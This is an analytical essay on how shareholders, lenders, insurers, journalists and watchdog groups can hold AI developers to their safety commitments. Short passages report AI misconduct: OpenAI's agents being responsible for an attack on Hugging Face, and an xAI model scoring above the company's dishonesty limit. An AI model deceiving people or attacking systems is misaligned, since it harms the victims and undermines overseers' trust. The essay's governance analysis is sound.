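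The climate proposals are a better model for enforcing a promise. They asked each company to explain how it would meet "the climate change-related commitments it has made", according to Insurance Journal (2026). All three boards opposed them, saying they already disclosed enough. A similar proposal on AI safety could ask a developer to publish a comply-or-explain statement on its safety framework, even though no listing rule requires one. Glass Lewis says investors look for a clear problem, and a known breach would give them one. For example, xAI released a model that scored above the company's own limit on dishonesty.

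A company that ignores its shareholders may also lose money later. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* notes that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting activist shareholders on the issue for years. This is one case, and investors may have raised many other concerns that never cost Meta anything.

#### Removing the founders' votes

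Alphabet and Meta have shares with ten votes each, most of which belong to their founders. At the 2026 meetings the founders held 52.9% of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8% at Meta, with less than 20% of the economic value. One can estimate what other shareholders wanted by assuming that the founders voted against every proposal:

support among others = (reported support × turnout) ÷ (turnout − founders' share)

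Turnout was 91.3% at Alphabet, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), and about 92% at Meta, according to Barchart's *Meta Platforms investors reject proposals as Zuckerberg bets big on AI*. For the climate proposal at Alphabet, the result is

(7.4% × 91.3%) ÷ (91.3% − 52.9%) ≈ 18%

Without the founders' votes, the same proposal would have received about 20% at Meta, close to the 18.4% at Amazon, which has no ten-vote shares. Support for the data proposal would have risen to about 29% at Alphabet and 30% at Meta. The AI proposals would therefore have done better but still lost. Proposals to give every share one vote would have won, with about 74% at Alphabet and 78% at Meta. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* puts the Alphabet figure at 96%, but it leaves out all the ten-vote shares, including those the founders don't own.

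### Votes against directors

An investor can also vote against the directors responsible for a broken promise. It would need to know who sat on the relevant committee, which is public, and what they had been told, which is harder to learn because board papers usually aren't public. American shareholders rarely use this power. Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026) found that directors continued to receive strong support.

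High vote totals can still hide opposition from shareholders other than the founder. Every Meta director got at least 82% of the vote in 2026. On the same assumptions as before, a director with exactly 82% would have lost by about 53% to 47% without the founder's votes.

At Anthropic and OpenAI, ordinary investors have even less say over who sits on the board.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
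| Who chooses directors | A trust elects four of seven; the founders control the vote on the others | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can remove them | The trust can remove the directors it elects | The Foundation, or two thirds of the shareholders within limits |
| Votes of large partners | Amazon's and Google's shares have no general voting rights | Microsoft can take part in a vote to remove directors |

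#### Anthropic

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic may weigh the public interest against profit. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it didn't consider this legal form sufficient, because it makes directors accountable only to shareholders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, but the directors it elects form a majority of the board and could do so.

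The seven founders hold a 50.1% voting majority on most other matters, including shareholder proposals. L.A. Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) reports that they will keep this majority until about three years after fewer than three of them remain at the company. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so investors still won't be able to replace the whole board at once. thezvi reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

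If Anthropic broke a safety promise, its outside shareholders could not pass a proposal or defeat a director without the founders' help. They could complain to the trust, which has the power to act. The arrangement would also stop shareholders from forcing Anthropic to drop a promise that was costing them money, as it was intended to do.

#### OpenAI

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds special rights to appoint the company's board. Not For Private Gain, a group critical of the company's restructuring, says in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The group worries that shareholders could use this power against directors who put the mission before profit.

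Shareholders other than the Foundation would need to be nearly unanimous to carry a removal it opposed. In October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*. If each share had one vote, a removal opposed by the Foundation would have needed the support of about 90% of the other shares, so Microsoft could have blocked it. Later share sales have changed these stakes.

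The California Attorney General got stronger safety terms from OpenAI than any investor is known to have obtained. OpenAI accepted the terms, set out in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), in return for being able to restructure without a legal challenge. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop a release even if it falls within the company's own risk thresholds. The attorney general can take disputes to a San Francisco court.

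When OpenAI's restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. Not For Private Gain also notes that the Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, which may make it favour speed.

Investors can have influence without votes. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity. They undid the board's decision by threatening to take their money and work elsewhere. There is no comparable case of investors using that threat to make a developer keep a safety promise.

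### Selling shares

A shareholder can sell its shares when a company breaks a safety commitment, but the sale protects its money only if it learns of the breach before the price falls. The company loses nothing directly, because another investor buys the shares. Many sales together could still hurt the company by lowering its share price, which makes raising money more expensive and reduces the value of employees' shares.

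Research on ethical investing suggests that refusing to own a company's shares usually has little effect on the company. In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen concluded that such refusals raise the cost of capital too little to change companies' decisions, because other investors will buy the shares at a slight discount. Their model describes investors who dislike a whole industry. A scandal at one AI developer might also lower what other investors expect it to earn, and its shares could then fall much further.

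Many of Anthropic's early investors can't sell their shares yet. Most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days after the November 2026 listing, and the founders and anyone who owns more than 0.5% have to wait up to a year, although the company allowed some shares to be sold earlier.

### Suing the board

Investors can sue over false statements, and shareholders can also sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee a serious risk. Such a suit is hard to win in Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, because the shareholders must show that the directors made no real effort to set up a reporting system or knowingly ignored its warnings. Before suing, shareholders can ask to inspect some company records, usually board minutes and formal board papers.

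After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors, arguing that the board had no committee or regular process for airplane safety. A judge allowed the case to proceed in 2021, and the directors' insurers then paid $237.5 million to settle it. An AI developer with an active safety committee, as Anthropic has, would be harder to sue, even if the developer had broken a promise. But minutes showing that the committee knew of a skipped test and did nothing would be valuable evidence for shareholders.

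Delaware law also lets shareholders in a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance profit against the public interest. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if that is less. The $2 million threshold applies at Anthropic, and many investors could meet it. However, the law protects any informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it, unless no sensible person would have approved it. Directors could probably defend most early releases and most pauses under that standard.

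### Lenders and the Equator Principles

A lender gets back at most its money plus interest, so it has more reason than a shareholder to avoid a gamble. The loan contract can require the borrower to provide information every few months and let the lender demand early repayment after a breach.

Banks have used such contracts to impose voluntary standards since 2003, when ten of them adopted the Equator Principles for loans to large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. The bank applies them in several steps:

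1. It classes the project by the harm it might do to people and the environment.
2. For the riskier projects, the borrower assesses the harm, consults the people affected and writes a plan to limit it.
3. An independent consultant reviews this work.
4. The loan agreement requires the borrower to follow the plan and report on it regularly.
5. If the borrower breaks the agreement, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If that fails, the bank may declare a default.

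AI contracts could copy the fourth step, which makes the borrower's own plan legally binding. But no outside body enforces the principles, and banks can leave, as Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo did in 2024. In the United States and other rich countries, the assessment also relies largely on compliance with local law.

An AI data centre can be a project under these rules, but they cover its effects on land, water, air and local people, not the models a tenant trains there, so a bank could apply them fully without asking about a safety framework.

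In June 2026 a group including Apollo, Blackstone and Broadcom began seeking about $35 billion of debt to provide Anthropic with more than a gigawatt of computing capacity. Tech Times' *Anthropic AI Safety Warning Meets $35B Compute Deal* (2026) explains that a separate company buys the chips and leases the capacity to Anthropic. The lenders rely on the lease payments. The article mentions no safety condition, but the detailed terms of such loans are normally private.

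A condition in the loan alone would bind only the company that owns the chips, so that company would have to put the same condition in its lease to Anthropic. The penalty would also have to be large enough to matter. An extra 0.1 percentage points of interest on $35 billion is $35 million a year, while the developer in the earlier example saved $2 billion by breaking a promise. Refusing the next loan would be a much bigger threat. But if Anthropic kept a promise to stop training, lenders could be the first to object, because the pause might reduce the income it needs to pay its leases.

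### Insurers

An insurer can charge a developer less for following good safety practices, require them as a condition of cover, or exclude AI risks altogether. It learns about those practices mainly from the developer's application. If the developer falsely claims there that it tests every model, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy or refuse a claim under existing law, which gives the developer's safety promise legal force.

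Insurance premiums alone give a frontier developer little reason to keep a safety commitment. Suppose an insurer offers $500 million of cover and thinks that skipping a test raises the yearly chance of a full claim from 1% to 3%. Its expected yearly payout rises from $5 million to $15 million. Even if the insurer passed on the whole increase, the developer would pay only $10 million more a year.

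Insurers have so far tended to avoid AI risks. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard clauses from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. Even the higher figure is small for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

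If an insurer excludes AI accidents from a policy, the developer has to pay for them itself, which may make it more careful. But the insurer then has no reason to check whether the developer is preventing them. Directors may respond more strongly than the company, since they could have to pay claims personally if their own insurance excluded AI.

Insurers might have more influence through the developer's customers. A bank or hospital needs insurance far more than Anthropic does, and its insurer could refuse to cover losses from AI models whose developers had no independent safety audit. But no insurer could cover the worst outcomes. American law deals with the same problem in nuclear power by requiring plant owners to buy private cover and contribute to a shared fund, and by limiting their liability beyond that. Nuclear insurers have influence because plant owners must buy insurance, which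 AI developers are not required to do.

### Whether investors want safety or growth

Pension funds and index funds own small parts of thousands of companies and hold them for decades. A disaster that damaged the whole economy would cost them far more than they could gain from one AI developer. They therefore seem likely to support safety commitments, though in any particular case this depends on the size and likelihood of the gains and losses.

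Suppose a fund has $1 trillion in assets, including a $30 billion stake in an AI developer. Breaking a safety commitment would raise the developer's value by 5%, earning the fund $1.5 billion, but might cause a disaster that destroyed 30% of the fund's assets, or $300 billion. The fund would lose on average if the breach raised the chance of the disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points. An investor whose only asset was a $30 billion stake in the developer would accept an increase of up to 5 points, because it could lose at most $30 billion. The diversified fund's limit is a tenth as high, but it would still gain on average from a breach that added 0.1 points.

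A fund's managers may be less cautious than its members would like. Clients often compare a manager's results with the market every year, and a manager who avoided AI shares during a boom would lose clients long before any disaster proved the decision right. An index fund can't sell a developer's shares while the developer remains in its index. Any fund that paid to investigate a developer would share the benefit with every other investor.

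Anthropic's public shareholders will earn money only if the shares rise, because the company doesn't expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future. Market prices may not reflect the most extreme risk. thezvi observes that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so no investor can profit by preparing for that outcome.

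## How journalists and watchdog groups expose broken promises

Investors, insurers and cloud companies can act on a broken safety promise only after they learn of it, often from the news. Journalists can't impose penalties, but once they publish evidence of a breach, the public can see whether regulators and suppliers ignore it. The reporting also gives those enforcers something specific to investigate, as *The Guardian*'s report on an Israeli intelligence unit did for Microsoft. In the earlier model, publicity therefore raises both d, the chance of detection, and R, the reputational harm an enforcer avoids by acting.

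Watchdog groups, most of them small non-profits, compare what a company promised with what it has published, and pass their findings to reporters and officials.

### Who uncovers corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who first exposed alleged frauds at large American companies. They started with 2,171 investor lawsuits from 1996 to 2004 and kept those against domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, excluding cases that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million. This left 216 alleged frauds, few of which were ever proven, because such cases almost always settle without any admission of wrongdoing.

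For each fraud, they read about 800 news articles to find out who first exposed it, which wasn't always the person who became famous for doing so. They credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not to Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower. Companies' own boards and managers exposed some of the frauds. The table shows who exposed the other 152.

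| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

No bank or stock exchange was the first to expose any of the frauds. Journalists did best with the biggest ones. Their share rose to 24% when cases were weighted by the fines and settlements that followed.

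Dyck and colleagues explain these results by who had access to information and who gained from revealing it. A big story helps a journalist's career. Of the 17 journalists who exposed a fraud, 18% had moved to a better job within a year and none to a worse one. Among similar journalists at the same publications, 10% had moved to a better job and 12% to a worse one. Nearly all of the 17 worked for the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times*, *Business Week* or *Fortune*. Auditors had the opposite incentive. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud soon lost the client, compared with about 15% when somebody else exposed it. Even so, auditors' share of detections rose from 6% to 24% after a 2002 auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

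The study can't include frauds that nobody discovered, and an employee may have secretly tipped off some of the journalists. AI safety promises are probably harder to investigate than company accounts. A fraud tends to come out when a company runs short of money, but a developer that skips a safety test may never have an accident that reveals it.

### Press coverage in Russia

Exposure doesn't guarantee that a company will change its behaviour. In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008) studied the effect of press coverage in Russia between 1999 and 2002, when companies often cheated their minority shareholders. Because the worst abuses attract the most articles and also the most pressure from other sources, simply comparing cases with more and less coverage would exaggerate the effect of the press.

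The researchers got around this by using the shareholdings of the Hermitage Fund, an investment fund that lobbied British and American newspapers to cover abuses at companies it partly owned. The fund's holdings at the start of the period helped predict which abuses got coverage, but were unlikely to depend on how bad later abuses would be. When the researchers used only the variation in coverage predicted by these holdings, coverage still made a company more likely to reverse an abuse. Coverage seems to have worked partly by damaging companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act.

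Zingales (2008) reports that one more article in the *Financial Times* or the *Wall Street Journal* raised the chance of a reversal by five percentage points. Coverage had this effect only when the company had violated a widely accepted norm.

That condition matters for AI. Most people agree that a company's software shouldn't break into a stranger's computers, but few have a view on which tests a developer should run before releasing a model. A Russian company that wanted foreign investors also had more reason to worry about coverage in the *Financial Times* than an AI developer has when investors are competing to fund it.

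### Promises checked against published documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report, although it had promised the White House in 2023 to publish one for each significant new model. Google told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that a report would follow. Following critical press coverage, it published a short model card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google told TIME that it was keeping them. The coverage may have led Google to publish sooner, but the company had said it would publish the document anyway.

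Google faced a different allegation in February 2026. Its safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, Gemini 3's updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project asked where the new risk evaluations were. A Google spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. The spokesperson later added that Google had done further tests and found the model safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. She may be right, but outsiders can't tell from a score which model produced it.

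In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking a promise that California law makes binding. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, sets out the evidence. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories:

- cyberattacks;
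- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer direct or stop the AI.

OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. None of the three safety reports mentioned a tier.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with the law. It described its older Preparedness Framework, under which it had tested the models, as the foundation of its approach, and said that the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. This answers part of the complaint, because the company had clearly assessed cyberattacks. But according to the Midas Project, the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, a danger that OpenAI's own agents had just drawn wide attention to. Anyone can check the missing tiers by reading four public documents. The state's attorney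 general would have to pursue any violation, since private groups can't enforce SB 53. Three violations could bring a fine of up to $3 million.

A change can also follow an allegation even if the company admits nothing. After Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded xAI's limit on dishonesty, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49% on the same test, just under the 50% limit. It is unclear whether the criticism contributed to the change.

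### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators more access to OpenAI. On 1 October the company fired three safety researchers. Two of them say the company objected to their contact with outside evaluators.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Mikita Balesni wrote that the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He denies sharing company secrets. The third researcher, Jasmine Wang, was told that she had improperly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the inbox for her work and couldn't get the access removed.

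KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that all three had violated its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. In an internal memo, OpenAI said that it does not fire people for raising concerns and that it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including continuing to work with outside evaluators. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

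The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. Wang accepts that she had access to the inbox, and OpenAI may have a legitimate reason to keep personnel records private. But Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI repeated its accusation without publishing any support for it. Koch and his co-authors are not neutral, since they help AI whistleblowers.

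The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was justified. Staff who don't know exactly what is allowed will tend to be more cautious than the rules require, and the researchers wrote that their former colleagues already were. An evaluator who depends on those colleagues for documents and explanations would learn less, even with all the access Altman promised.

### Scorecards and dossiers

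Some groups publish broad assessments instead of single allegations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asks outside experts to grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. None of the seven companies got better than a D for its plans to prevent a catastrophic loss of control. These grades cover safety practices in general, so a low grade isn't evidence of a broken promise.

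The Midas Project and The Tech Oversight Project's *New Report from Tech Watchdogs Exposes OpenAI's Troubled History* (2025) announced "The OpenAI Files", a dossier with more than 200 sources, including public statements by dozens of former employees. It accused OpenAI of repeatedly missing safety commitments and opposed its plan to restructure. Four months later, California's attorney general let the restructuring go ahead with conditions. Many other groups had lobbied against the plan, so it is hard to say how much the dossier influenced the decision.

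A year after that agreement, the watchdog scorecard *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI on the conditions. One of them required the OpenAI Foundation to appoint, within a year, another director who didn't also sit on the company's board. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. According to the scorecard, OpenAI met the minimum requirement but not the intent, because nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sat on both boards. Because the condition was precise and had a deadline, critics could dispute the company's motives but had no grounds to claim that it had broken the agreement.

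### Facial recognition and the police

Campaigns sometimes fail for years and then succeed quickly. In 2018 hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) campaigned for the same thing, using its own tests and earlier academic research that had found racial bias in such software. Amazon kept selling it. Shareholders proposed a ban on sales to government agencies in 2019 and an independent study in 2020. Amazon tried to keep both proposals off the ballot, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped it. Shareholders then voted both proposals down.

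In May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against racism and police violence spread across the country. IBM announced in June that it would stop selling facial recognition to the police, and Amazon and Microsoft soon did the same. Microsoft's president acknowledged the other two companies' decisions when he explained his own. (Amazon at first promised only a one-year pause.)

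In *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest*, Cihon, Schuett and Baum credit the result to non-profits, the public, governments and the companies' managers. They think the ACLU's campaign may have helped make it possible. They don't credit the press separately, though it reported the research and the protests. The companies also hadn't broken a promise. The case mainly shows that evidence gathered during a failed campaign can become useful when the public starts to care, which fits the Russian finding about accepted norms.

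Press and staff worked together more directly at Google in 2018. After Gizmodo revealed the company's part in Project Maven, more than 3,000 employees signed a letter against it, and Google withdrew. The Intercept then revealed Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and Google ended that too after more than 1,000 employees objected. A leak makes it easier for other staff to speak, because someone has already taken the risk of making the story public. But letters alone often fail. Amazon refused to stop providing AI for oil extraction, even after about 6,000 employees asked it to and a shareholder proposal supported them.

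### What publicity misses

Reporters cover products more than the research and testing that come before them, because outsiders can see the products but the earlier work is often secret. Most of the allegations against Google, OpenAI and xAI were based on comparing one public document with another. If a company ran a promised test badly and published a reassuring summary, comparing public documents would not reveal the problem.

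**Confidentiality agreements.** In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements within days. The company may have given in so quickly because readers could easily see that taking away earned pay is unfair. OpenAI later published its full whistleblowing policy, the only company of the seven in the 2025 *AI Safety Index* to have done so. Ordinary agreements to protect trade secrets remain in force, and these can cover safety test results.

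Few readers could judge whether OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, and news organisations struggle to hire people who could explain it because AI companies pay them far more. Small watchdog groups have the expertise but little money. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project and several other critics, asking about their funding and communications. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. Answering a subpoena can take up much of a small organisation's time, while for OpenAI it is a minor expense.

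News coverage peaks after an accident and then fades. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* warns that extreme risks may get little coverage because nothing like them has happened before. Several safety promises, such as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons, concern these risks.

Companies can also get worse publicity for being open. Suppose two developers each make 20 promises and break 4 of them. One publishes enough for outsiders to check 15 promises, and they find 3 breaches. The other publishes enough to check only 5, and they find 1. The more open company appears three times as bad, although both behaved equally well. Its lawyers will probably advise it to publish less.

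A scorecard can correct this by counting the promises a company has shown it kept. The open company would then score 12 out of 20 and the secretive one 4. Wang and colleagues scored the White House commitments in much the same way. Journalists rarely report this way, since a company's failure to prove it kept a promise is a weaker story than a confirmed breach.

### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

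Dyck and colleagues found that 82% of whistleblowing employees who gave their names said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their jobs. Between 37% and 45% of whistleblowing employees hid their identity (the paper gives both figures). A 2002 federal law gave such employees more protection, but the researchers found no evidence that it led more of them to come forward.

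Financial rewards seem to have worked better. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The Act applies to much of the healthcare industry because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Frivolous lawsuits also made up a smaller share of cases in healthcare, so the rewards didn't seem to encourage baseless accusations.

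Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer may not punish employees who work on the risk of serious incidents for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues that it has violated the act. Skipping a test promised in its legally required framework would count as a violation. But the act doesn't list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR among the people these employees may tell, so it would offer little help to someone fired for talking to them. It protects employees who report a broken promise from a purely voluntary document only if the breach creates a specific and substantial danger.

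Lawmakers could extend the protection to conversations with an accredited evaluator about a promised test. They could also require a developer that dismisses a safety researcher to give its reasons in writing to an independent official, who could examine confidential evidence in private. Such an official could have judged OpenAI's case against the three researchers without revealing any secrets.

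Rewards would be harder to arrange. A 15% to 30% share of SB 53's maximum fine would be $150,000 to $300,000, probably less than a senior researcher at a frontier developer earns in a year. The successful whistleblowers in the fraud study received $46.7 million on average. An employee who shows that a developer misled investors could receive more, because the SEC pays 10% to 30% of penalties above $1 million.

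### Fixed reporting dates

If a company has set a public deadline, a reporter can tell that it was missed without an inside source. Koch complains that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack only after the victim had announced it, though OpenAI says it didn't yet know at that point that its agents were responsible. In his stronger example, the company kept quiet for weeks about at least one other incident, until outside investigators found it. Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been "as fast as we would have liked", but nobody could say how late it was because there was no public deadline.

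SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, but those reports aren't public. A voluntary promise could go further by committing a developer to publish:

1. a safety report on the day it releases a model, with a result for every promised test;
2. a short notice of any serious incident within 15 days, with technical details to follow once they can't help attackers;
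3. a statement every three months that lists all broken commitments, or confirms that there were none.

The quarterly statement matters most for promises that can be broken without leaving a trace, because a regulator or investor could use a false denial against the company. Regular dates would also give reporters a reason to return to the subject when there had been no recent accident. If every developer published the same items on the same day, the more open ones would no longer stand out for their admissions.

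A company can meet a publication deadline with a document that has too little detail to be useful. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was so brief that outside experts said they couldn't use it to judge the model's safety. A promise to publish a safety report would therefore have to specify the contents as well as the date, so that a reporter could see which test result was missing.
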